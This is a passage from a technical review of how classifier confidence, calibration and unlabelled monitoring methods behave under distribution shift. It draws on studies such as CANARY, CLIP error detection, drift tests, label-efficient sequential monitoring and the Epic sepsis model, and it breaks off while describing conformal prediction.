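CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence by AUROC in 379 of 385 combinations of model and shifted dataset, across five models. Its largest loss was 0.0002. But its average gains were also small, from 0.001 to 0.009, and were largest in the model whose softmax confidence was least informative. So far, these results come only from the method's designers.

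Shin and Kim also explain why most feature distances add little to confidence. Training separates the categories in feature space, and the softmax already uses that separation. Measuring distance to the predicted category instead of the whole training set raised a distance score's AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 when they combined it with confidence.

In a small test on unshifted images, adding a feature distance to softmax-based scores made error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared scores for finding its errors. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923, and a simple feature distance had 0.822. Combining confidence and entropy gave 0.924, but adding the distance lowered this to 0.881. The distance was cruder than Mahalanobis distance, and a single training run can't show that such combinations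 generally fail.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also reports that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at finding errors, but it cites a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no single score was best throughout.

### Better calibration can make errors harder to find

Training methods that improve calibration can weaken the ranking of predictions by confidence. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested five such methods, including label smoothing, mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels) and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

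The researchers trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each method. In all 40 combinations, the average AUROC was lower than after ordinary training, though some differences were small. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced expected calibration error from 4.1% to 3.0% but lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered AUROC to 0.819. Focal loss cut the calibration error to 1.6% and left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.907. On ImageNet, the three methods they tested lowered AUROC less, from 0.859 to between 0.848 and 0.857.

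A hypothetical classifier that is right 90% of the time shows how this can happen. Before calibration training, its confidence averages 0.98 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, so its overall mean of 0.967 is too high. After training, the averages are 0.905 and 0.855. The overall mean is now 0.90, which matches the accuracy, but the gap between the two averages has shrunk from 0.13 to 0.05. If individual scores vary as much as before, the scores for right and wrong answers overlap more.

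Mixup still lowered AURC in three of the four networks on CIFAR-100, because AURC also depends on accuracy. A team that adopts one of these methods should therefore compare risk–coverage curves as well as calibration error. The same applies to the combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation that halved ECE in Roschewitz and colleagues' tests on unseen subtypes. Zhu and colleagues tested only unshifted images, so their results do not show how much such a method would worsen ranking under shift.

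Correcting confidence after training does less harm but also helps less. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but barely moved classifiers closer to a perfect ranking. Ensembles of five networks came closest, because averaging networks can change how predictions are ranked. Classifiers fell further from a perfect ranking on corrupted images and on tissue samples from another hospital.

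Zhu and colleagues proposed another change to training, which was to look for weights that could be altered slightly with little effect on the network's predictions. They reasoned that correct answers would then still score clearly higher than the alternatives. The change raised AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938 for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10.

### Vision-language models

CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions. To classify an image, it compares the image with a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of a cat", and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. It needs no training on those particular categories, so people use it on many kinds of images that its developers did not prepare it for.

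CLIP's confidence is least useful on some of the tasks where it makes the most errors. *ViLU* (2025) tested CLIP on 13 datasets and found that how well its confidence detected errors was closely related to its accuracy. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.641. A user with a new kind of image would not know CLIP's accuracy in advance, and so would not know whether to trust its confidence.

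Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, measured almost the same value on EuroSAT, 0.65, and 0.76 to 0.86 on five other datasets. A recent calibration method raised the average over all six datasets by only about 0.6 points.

Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why calibration is not enough to detect errors. In a perfectly calibrated model, the accuracy of the accepted answers equals their average confidence, so if that average is 0.85, 15% of the accepted answers are wrong. This shows that calibration doesn't guarantee good error detection, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that calibration itself impairs it. The limit comes from the many intermediate confidences, and a calibrated model whose confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1 would not have this limit.

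Their own method trains a small network to choose a separate temperature for each image, so it can change how the answers rank by confidence. With 16 labelled images per category, it raised AUROC on all six datasets, by 5.6 points on average and from 0.65 to 0.79 on EuroSAT. When the researchers fitted it on some categories and applied it to others, the average gain fell to about half a point, because the method had mostly learned about the categories in its labelled examples.

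CLIP is also inconsistent at detecting unfamiliar images. *COOkeD* (2025) reports that it is generally better when these images are very different from the expected ones. In an unfamiliar domain, such as pictures of textures, it is very poor at detecting new categories that resemble the known ones. A much smaller ResNet-18 trained on textures did significantly better.

### Where detection works best

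Confidence is most useful when a shift makes images harder to classify but leaves the model fairly accurate. Jaeger and colleagues' ViT classified 93% of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, which means 68 errors per 1,000 answers if it never abstained. When it abstained on the predictions with the lowest softmax scores, it made about 10 errors per 1,000 answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. Shin and Kim's average AUROC of about 0.85 on shifted photographs is also well above chance. A clinic or a wildlife survey that ignored such a score would lose a lot of protection against errors.

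The operator also needs a cutoff that suits the new data, which requires some labelled examples from it. Gogulapati's method estimates how many. For each possible cutoff, it calculates an upper limit on the error rate from the labelled cases that the cutoff accepts. If *m* accepted answers are all correct, the limit is

$$1 - \delta^{1/m}$$

where *δ* is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. For a single cutoff and a *δ* of 5%, showing that the risk is below 5% takes 59 correct answers in a row. Gogulapati examined 315 combinations of score, cutoff and sample size, and divided *δ* among them so that the limits would all hold together. That raises the requirement to 171.

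With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a target error rate of 5%, the best entropy cutoff accepted 85% of the test images, and 2% of the accepted answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, no feature-distance cutoff met the target. These error limits apply only to images from the same source as the labelled ones, so a hospital that bought a new scanner would have to label new scans and choose the cutoff again.

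Some confident errors would remain even then. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong category, because softmax confidence would be high and the distance to the predicted category small, just as for a correct answer. To catch such errors, they suggest adding information from outside the features, such as measurements of the raw image.

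## Can a monitor notice a fall in accuracy before labels arrive?

A monitor can often detect changes in a model's inputs or outputs, but it can't determine whether accuracy has fallen without either labels (the correct answers for individual cases) or an assumption about the shift. Labels often arrive late, as when the clinic in the earlier example waited three months for each biopsy, and some never arrive. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan. Labels can also be expensive. *McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) studied models that predict failures of hard disks and computing jobs, where experts have to label the data by hand.

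Before labels arrive, most monitors use the inputs, the model's answers and its confidence. They assess a batch of cases at once, whereas failure detection scores apply to single predictions.

### Tests for changed inputs

A drift test compares recent inputs with a reference set from before the model's release and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. Images are difficult to compare directly because they contain thousands of pixel values. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore tested several ways of first reducing each image to a few numbers. Using the classifier's own output probabilities worked best.

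With ten categories, each image gives ten probabilities. For each category, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the share of images whose probability is below some value *z*. It finds the *z* at which this share differs most between the reference set and the new images:

$$D = \max_z \bigl|F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\bigr|$$

If 30% of the reference images had a "cat" probability below 0.01 but only 18% of the new ones do, *D* is at least 0.12. Testing ten categories gives ten chances of a false alarm, so each test must limit its false-alarm rate to 0.5% to keep the overall rate below 5%.

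Rabanser and colleagues tried a test for detecting shifts on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which they altered by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one category. The test detected 47% of the simulated shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. It detected strong rotations and zooms every time with 10,000 images, but detected mild noise only 10% of the time. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect.

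New subtypes could be hard to find for the same reason. If every photograph in Su and colleagues' ImageNet-25 tests showed an unseen subtype, the share of predictions in the top confidence bin would fall from 80% to 50%, and a few dozen photographs would probably reveal the drop. If only one in ten showed one, the share would fall to 77%, and a monitor would need well over 1,000 photographs to detect the drop reliably.

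Drift tests also flag harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and gave it photographs taken from the other. The test correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed was split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

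Collecting more data makes harmless alarms more likely. When the two samples contain *n* cases each, a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm if *D* exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 0.061 for 1,000 cases and 0.006 for 100,000. A busy website could therefore get an alarm from a shift of less than one percentage point in some quantity.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tried to avoid irrelevant alarms by testing only the features that matter most to the model's predictions. Retraining only when this test raised an alarm gave similar accuracy to retraining at fixed intervals, and saved about 30,000 labels for job failures and 260,000 for disk failures. But a change in an important feature can still be harmless, and the test can't measure how much accuracy has fallen.

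### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A calibrated model's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so the simplest estimate of accuracy is the mean confidence on the new inputs. In the invented example with 1,000 predictions, this estimate is 89.75% after the shift, but the true accuracy is 65.5%.

If a monitor uses mean confidence to estimate accuracy, its error is the gap between the two. In Garg and colleagues' tests, that gap averaged 26 to 30 points for new subtypes, even after temperature scaling.

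Another method, the difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the accuracy measured before the shift:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - (\text{conf}_{\text{old}} - \text{conf}_{\text{new}})$$

Subtracting the drop in mean confidence from the accuracy on ordinary data removes any miscalibration that was already present and stays constant. In the invented comparison of image models, the older model had 80% accuracy and 84% mean confidence on ordinary data, and 62% mean confidence under severe shift. The formula estimates its accuracy under shift as 80 − (84 − 62) = 58%, which is closer to the true 40% than the mean confidence of 62% is. For the newer model, the formula gives 61%, which is further from the true 50% than the mean confidence of 52% is.

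A developer could also estimate from past shifts how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence, but would then need to know which kind of shift had occurred, because the ratio varies by kind. For Su and colleagues' network trained from scratch, a 10-point drop in confidence would imply a 27-point loss of accuracy under new subtypes but a 13-point loss under image corruption.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy by counting the cases above a confidence threshold instead of averaging their scores. The developer sets the threshold using labelled data from before the shift, so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. Suppose the model gets 85 of 1,000 labelled cases wrong, and 85 cases have a confidence below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62, and if 200 of 1,000 new cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy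 is 80%.

The cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model got wrong, as long as there are as many of them as there are errors. The method can work even for a badly calibrated model if the two counts still match after the shift. It fails when a shift produces many errors with high confidence, because it counts those cases as correct. Confident silent failures are errors of this kind, so they make all three estimates too optimistic.

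### Disagreement between models

Separately trained networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree more on unfamiliar ones, so a monitor can use their rate of disagreement as an estimate of the error rate. Suppose a share $p_k$ of the networks gives answer *k* for a certain kind of image. Two networks chosen at random disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

If the correct answers occur in the same proportions as the networks' answers, the average error rate equals the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree. For example, suppose that for each image in a group, 80% of networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two networks then disagree 32% of the time. If 80% of the images are cats and the rest are dogs, the networks' average error rate is also 32%. If only half are cats, the error rate is 50%, but the disagreement rate is still 32%.

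Estimating accuracy from the networks' disagreement requires the group of networks to be calibrated. Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles were much better calibrated on shifted ImageNet photographs than on shifted ad-click data, which suggests that disagreement would be a much better guide to accuracy on some tasks than on others.

The disagreement rate between two models sets a lower bound on their average error rate, without any assumption about the shift. When they give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of cases, their average error rate over all cases must therefore be at least 15%. However, agreement doesn't show that either model is right. If both models give the same wrong labels to the same 150 of 1,000 images and label the rest correctly, they never disagree.

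Newer methods try to make a model disagree with itself. *When to Trust a PFN* describes Detectron, which trains a small ensemble to disagree on the new batch and checks how often it succeeds. The paper's own method, CALD, is for transformers that read a whole table of labelled examples with each new case, and it works as follows:

1. Set aside some familiar labelled cases, called anchors.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the model to stay right on the anchors while contradicting its own earlier answers on a new, unlabelled batch.
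3. Measure the loss on the anchors afterwards.
4. Compare it with the losses from many earlier runs in which the batch was known to be familiar, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

A low loss is a bad sign here because it suggests that the new batch is very different from the anchors, so the model can contradict the answers on the batch with little effect on the anchors. If the batch resembled the anchors, changing those answers would also damage the answers on the anchors.

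If the alarm sounds when the loss falls within the lowest share *α* of losses from *K* runs on familiar data, the false-alarm rate is at most *α* + 1/(*K* + 1), or 6% for *α* = 5% and *K* = 99. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and offered the best trade-off on harmless ones. But for the main comparison, the researchers chose one of CALD's settings using data known to be shifted, so the limit on false alarms doesn't apply there. The proof that harmful shifts lower the loss covers only extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

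### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a model predicts from patients' age, weight and medical history whether their blood pressure is high, which doctors define as above 140. The model is right about 915 of 1,000 patients, including 65 whom it labels "normal" and whose blood pressure is between 130 and 140. No other patients are in that range. Then a medical association lowers the limit to 130. The model is now wrong about those 65 patients, so its accuracy falls from 91.5% to 85%.

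This is concept shift. The patients' records are the same under both definitions, so the model's answers, its confidence and its disagreement with other models are the same too. Everything that a monitor without labels could calculate is identical, and therefore

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{accuracy } 91.5\%) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{accuracy } 85\%)$$

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this fall 5% of the time, no better than raising alarms at random. A more sophisticated algorithm could not improve on this, because it would have the same data.

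The argument also applies when the inputs do change. After a hospital buys a new scanner, a monitor may detect that the images look different. The model might read the new images as accurately as the old ones, or it might misread a third of them. The unlabelled images would be the same in either case, so the monitor could not use them to tell which had happened. Rabanser and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, a shift can reduce accuracy by any amount.

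Every method without labels therefore relies on an assumption that rules out some of these worlds.

| Method | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test for changed inputs | Accuracy falls when the inputs visibly change, and only then | The new blood-pressure limit; objects photographed from the other side |
| Mean confidence | The model stays calibrated | New subtypes |
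| Difference of confidences | Accuracy and confidence fall by the same amount | New subtypes |
| Thresholded confidence | The number of low-confidence cases still matches the number of errors | A shift that adds mostly confident errors |
| Disagreement | The models make different mistakes | Models that all learned the same misleading pattern |

Sometimes there is good reason to believe the assumption. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes how, in label shift, unlabelled inputs can be enough to estimate the new proportions of the answers, because each kind of case still looks the same. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients with influenza and 5% of other patients. If a share *π* of patients have influenza, it flags a share 0.05 + 0.75*π* of all patients. If it flags 12.5% of patients in July and 35% in January, the share with influenza has risen from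 10% to 40%.

The clinic can then calculate accuracy too, which fell from 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 93.5% in July to 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 89% in January. But if a new strain of influenza caused different symptoms, the 80% would no longer hold and both January figures would be wrong. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* therefore uses incoming labelled outcomes to test whether a proposed correction fits.

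### How many labels are enough?

A fairly small number of labels can reveal a large fall in accuracy. Suppose a clinic knows from a large test set that its model's error rate was 8.5%, and wants to notice if it rises to 15%. It accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The standard approximation for the number of random cases it must label is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{0.085 \times 0.915} + 0.84\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85}}{0.15 - 0.085}\right)^2 \approx 140$$

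The values 1.64 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

With 200 labels, the clinic would expect 17 errors at the old accuracy and 30 at the new one. An alarm set to go off at 25 or more errors would have a false-alarm rate of 3.4% and an 86% chance of detecting the fall. Small falls are much harder to detect. Noticing a drop from 91.5% to 90.5% would take about 5,000 labels.

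The labelled cases must be a random sample that includes answers the system accepted automatically. If the clinic used only the cases it had sent to a physician because the model's confidence was low, it would never check the model's confident errors.

Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If the clinic labelled 200 new cases and ran the test every month, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% per test would give about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results.

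Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a sequential test with a way of making a few labels go further. A helper model labels a large number of new cases, and a small set of true labels corrects for the helper's mistakes:

$$\text{estimated error} = \text{apparent error on unlabelled cases} + (\text{true error} - \text{apparent error on labelled cases})$$

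The apparent error is how often the monitored model disagrees with the helper. Suppose they disagree on 12% of the unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, they disagree on 10, but the monitored model is wrong on 15. Adding the difference as a correction gives an estimated error rate of 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. The correction makes the estimate right on average, even if the helper is poor. A better helper reduces the random variation in the estimate.

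The test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error since release has exceeded a limit. Zhang and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true average error passed the limit at step 600. Their test raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a test using only the labelled images. A test without any labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

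They also monitored a small language model that, from step 200, began to receive questions it couldn't answer. The average error passed the limit at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for the labels-only test. The delay is partly because the test averages over all steps since release, so a long good period hides recent errors. The experiments' default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarm further.

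Sequential tests without labels need assumptions like those in the table. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 test by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the monitored model's errors. Zhang and colleagues object that such tests need hard-to-check assumptions about the monitored model's calibration, which a shift can damage.

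Drift tests can still help decide which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, then checked the original model's answers on the inputs the classifier rated most likely to be new. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases.

### When the measurement itself is at fault

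A monitor can work as designed and still miss a failure because it measures the wrong thing. *Evaluation Blindness* calls measurements blind to a failure if they look the same as they would in a healthy system. The paper distinguishes failures that someone could have detected by installing an available measurement from failures that no function of the available signals can reveal. The failure caused by the new blood-pressure limit is of the second kind until someone supplies labels under the new definition.

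In March 2023, for example, developers reported that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently and write code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, people detected the change through forum posts about a week after it began, and no production alert fired. The developers' programs still received answers in the usual format, so checks for crashes or slow responses did not detect the change.

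The paper also cites Pandey's 2026 study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five measurement periods while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Accuracy was measured correctly but was the wrong metric for detecting that change. No standard metric in the study detected more than two of the seven kinds of failure examined.

These examples illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how common it is. *Evaluation Blindness* has a single independent author, Pandey, who also helped check the paper's classification of incidents. One of its leading examples, the British Post Office's Horizon system, was conventional accounting software. Auditors treated its output as true, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches.

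### The Epic sepsis model

The choice of labels can hide a model's poor performance, as it did with a hospital model for sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released the model in 2018 to give each hospital patient a regularly updated sepsis risk score. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

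Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what later happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the AUROC was 0.63.

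At the alert cutoff used in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. An early warning would have helped most when patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 of these patients.

Researchers found the problem by linking the scores to outcomes and choosing their own definition of sepsis; no automatic monitor had revealed it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores that came after clinicians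 had acted.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. The two results therefore measure different things, and a hospital that wants early warnings needs the Michigan team's result.

A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital system showed how much the timing of the scores matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to guessing, when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect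 that the model was partly detecting doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they had ordered.

This failure was silent operationally, since the scores kept arriving in the normal form, but it isn't evidence that the model became overconfident under distribution shift. Although the 2021 study found poor calibration, changing the definition of sepsis changes the share of patients counted as having it, which can make any risk score look miscalibrated. A drift test might also have missed the problem, because the flawed definition was there from the start.

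Michigan's result doesn't apply equally to every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the original model found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis were counted, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

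The new version also needs local labels. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert cutoff would have to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts, so the researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients. Even the researchers' own labels were incomplete. Their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed did not count as an error.

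## Which repairs and guarantees survive a shift?

Many methods are meant to keep a model's confidence reliable after a shift, and some come with mathematical guarantees. Each relies on advance knowledge of the shift, such as which inputs will become more common, or on correct answers that arrive afterwards. If that knowledge is wrong, the confidence scores or guarantees become wrong too, usually without warning.

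### Corrections fitted before the shift

Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data helps after a shift only if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays similar. It only partly corrected confidence on unseen subtypes, and it worsened the calibration of some newer image models on corrupted photographs. To find corrections that work better after a shift, Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and tested them under realistic shifts, including new subtypes, new mammography scanners, wildlife cameras in new places and tissue samples stained differently.

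For single models, the best correction under shift was to fit the temperature on ordinary images mixed with some unrelated ones. The unrelated images were photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. Adding them helped on all eight tasks, including the medical ones. With them, standard temperature scaling did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shift.

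A likely reason is that a mammogram classifier has no right answer for a photograph of a texture, so the fitted temperature comes out higher. A higher temperature lowers confidence on every image, which would also explain why, on several tasks, the correction improved calibration under shift but worsened it on ordinary images.

The choice of training loss made no consistent difference once the researchers corrected confidence after training. Without that correction, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. This combination would therefore most benefit developers who can't adjust a model's outputs after training.

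Ensembles needed different treatment. When Roschewitz and colleagues combined three networks at a time, adding textures often made calibration worse. Correcting each network separately on ordinary images and then averaging their predictions worked best. Correcting the average instead gave better calibration on ordinary images but worse calibration under shift, probably because averaging tends to lower confidence and a correction fitted afterwards undoes this.

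The usual corrections achieved much less under heavy cloud. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of models for satellite images, fitted a temperature on 400 clear images and then added simulated cloud. At the third of five cloud levels, the average accuracy of the 16 models fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling slightly raised the ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the models pretrained on Earth-observation images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose models. Both groups had an average ECE below 0.04 on clear images, so a temperature fitted to those images had little to correct.

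Ensembles helped only in some cases. For the Prithvi model, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third cloud level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. The ensembles in this study were also weaker, because each combined five final layers that received the same features from one frozen network, so their predictions could differ less. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged whole networks, as did the 2019 benchmark in which ensembles did best on images.

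The satellite study also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps a range of plausible functions instead of a single one. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. That trade-off might be acceptable, but only to someone who knows in advance that most images will be cloudy.

Abstaining did not solve the problem either. The excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which measures the extra error from ranking answers badly, rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 at the third cloud level. Rejecting the least confident tenth of answers improved accuracy less as the images got worse, and eventually did not improve it at all.

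Choosing the best-calibrated model in advance was also unreliable. The rank correlation between the models' ECE on clear images and under the third level of cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from 16 models, but the correlation also weakened under blur and sensor noise. Minderer and colleagues had found that good calibration carried over better between families of models on ImageNet.

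### Imitating the shift or reweighting for it

A developer who can guess what a shift will look like can imitate it. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) corrupt labelled images at several intensities and fit a temperature to each version. For each new batch of images, their method uses the temperature of the corrupted version whose mean confidence is closest to the batch's. A simpler variant fits one temperature to all the corrupted versions together and needs no new images.

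The matching works if equal mean confidence implies roughly equal accuracy, and whether it does depends on the kind of shift. For the same fall in confidence, Su and colleagues' network lost more accuracy on new subtypes than on corrupted images, so a temperature chosen to match corrupted images would leave it overconfident on new subtypes.

Reweighting instead uses unlabelled examples of the new inputs. It gives each old labelled example a weight equal to the ratio of the two densities, which is how common such an input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old:

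$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 labelled photographs show daytime scenes and 100 show night scenes, but in use half of the photographs will show night scenes. Each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each night photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. An engineer then fits the temperature as usual, except that an error on a night photograph counts nine times as much as one on a daytime photograph.

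Nobody knows these densities for real images, so the methods that Salvador and colleagues review train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a probability *d* of being new, the image's estimated weight is *d*/(1 − *d*). An image with a probability of 5/6 would get a weight of 5. These methods need access to the model's internal features, as well as new weights and a new temperature for every kind and strength of corruption.

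Large weights also make the result depend on a few examples. A common way to measure this is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size for the 1,000 photographs is about 360. If 99% of the new photographs were taken at night, it would be about 102. If the old collection contained no night photographs, reweighting could not make up for their absence. *Expectation Consistency Loss* criticises reweighting for this instability and also shows that the old and new inputs don't have to match completely.

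The weaker condition is that, at each level of confidence, the average probability of a right answer stays the same. For example, suppose a model reports 75% confidence for two kinds of input and is right half the time on both. If one kind becomes more common and the other rarer, answers at that confidence will still be right half the time. The model is still overconfident, but no more than it was before the shift. The paper's method trains models to meet this condition using unlabelled new inputs. Like reweighting, it assumes covariate shift, so it would not correct for a change in a medical association's definition of high blood pressure.

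### Lower confidence for unusual inputs

Density-aware calibration lowers confidence according to how unusual each input's features are. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Query2Uncertainty* to models that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. Such a model computes a set of features for each possible object. A second model, trained on the features of correctly detected objects, estimates how common similar features were in training.

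In the temperature version, that estimate changes the temperature for each object:

$$T(x) = T_0\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,u(x))\bigr)$$

Here *u*(*x*) is the standardised density of the features, which is low for unusual ones. The constant *s* sets how strongly density affects the temperature, and its fitted sign determines whether higher density raises or lowers it. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the temperature never changes by more than a fraction *γ*.

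The researchers also added density to isotonic regression, a method that replaces each confidence score with the accuracy observed at similar scores, without reversing the order of any two scores. The table shows results for the camera-based model, in per cent. The error is a version of ECE that compares confidence with the share of detected objects that are really there.

| Test data | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | With density added |
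|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted scenes | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Singapore, after training in Boston | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

Density helped in the new city, but on corrupted scenes most of the improvement came from isotonic regression fitted separately for each category of object. A single isotonic correction for all categories lowered the error on those scenes only from 13.0% to 12.0%.

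Beemelmanns and colleagues got some benefit from a correction fitted on ordinary data, while Li and Hoiem's novelty-based temperature usually gave none. The results of Roschewitz and colleagues fall in between. An earlier density-aware method clearly helped with mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue samples, and changed little on many of the other tasks.

The method can work only if a shift changes the features. In Su and colleagues' main tests, the features of unseen subtypes looked no more unusual than those of seen ones, so a density estimate would have had little to detect.

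### How conformal prediction works

The corrections described so far are meant to make a single number accurate. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compares this set to a doctor's list of the diagnoses that remain plausible.

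The method needs a score for how poorly an answer fits an input. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that answer. Suppose a developer wants the set to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time and has 999 labelled cases that the model did not train on:

1. Calculate the score of the correct answer in each of the 999 cases.
2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
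3. For a new case, calculate the score of every possible answer.
4. Put every answer whose score is at or below the threshold in the set.

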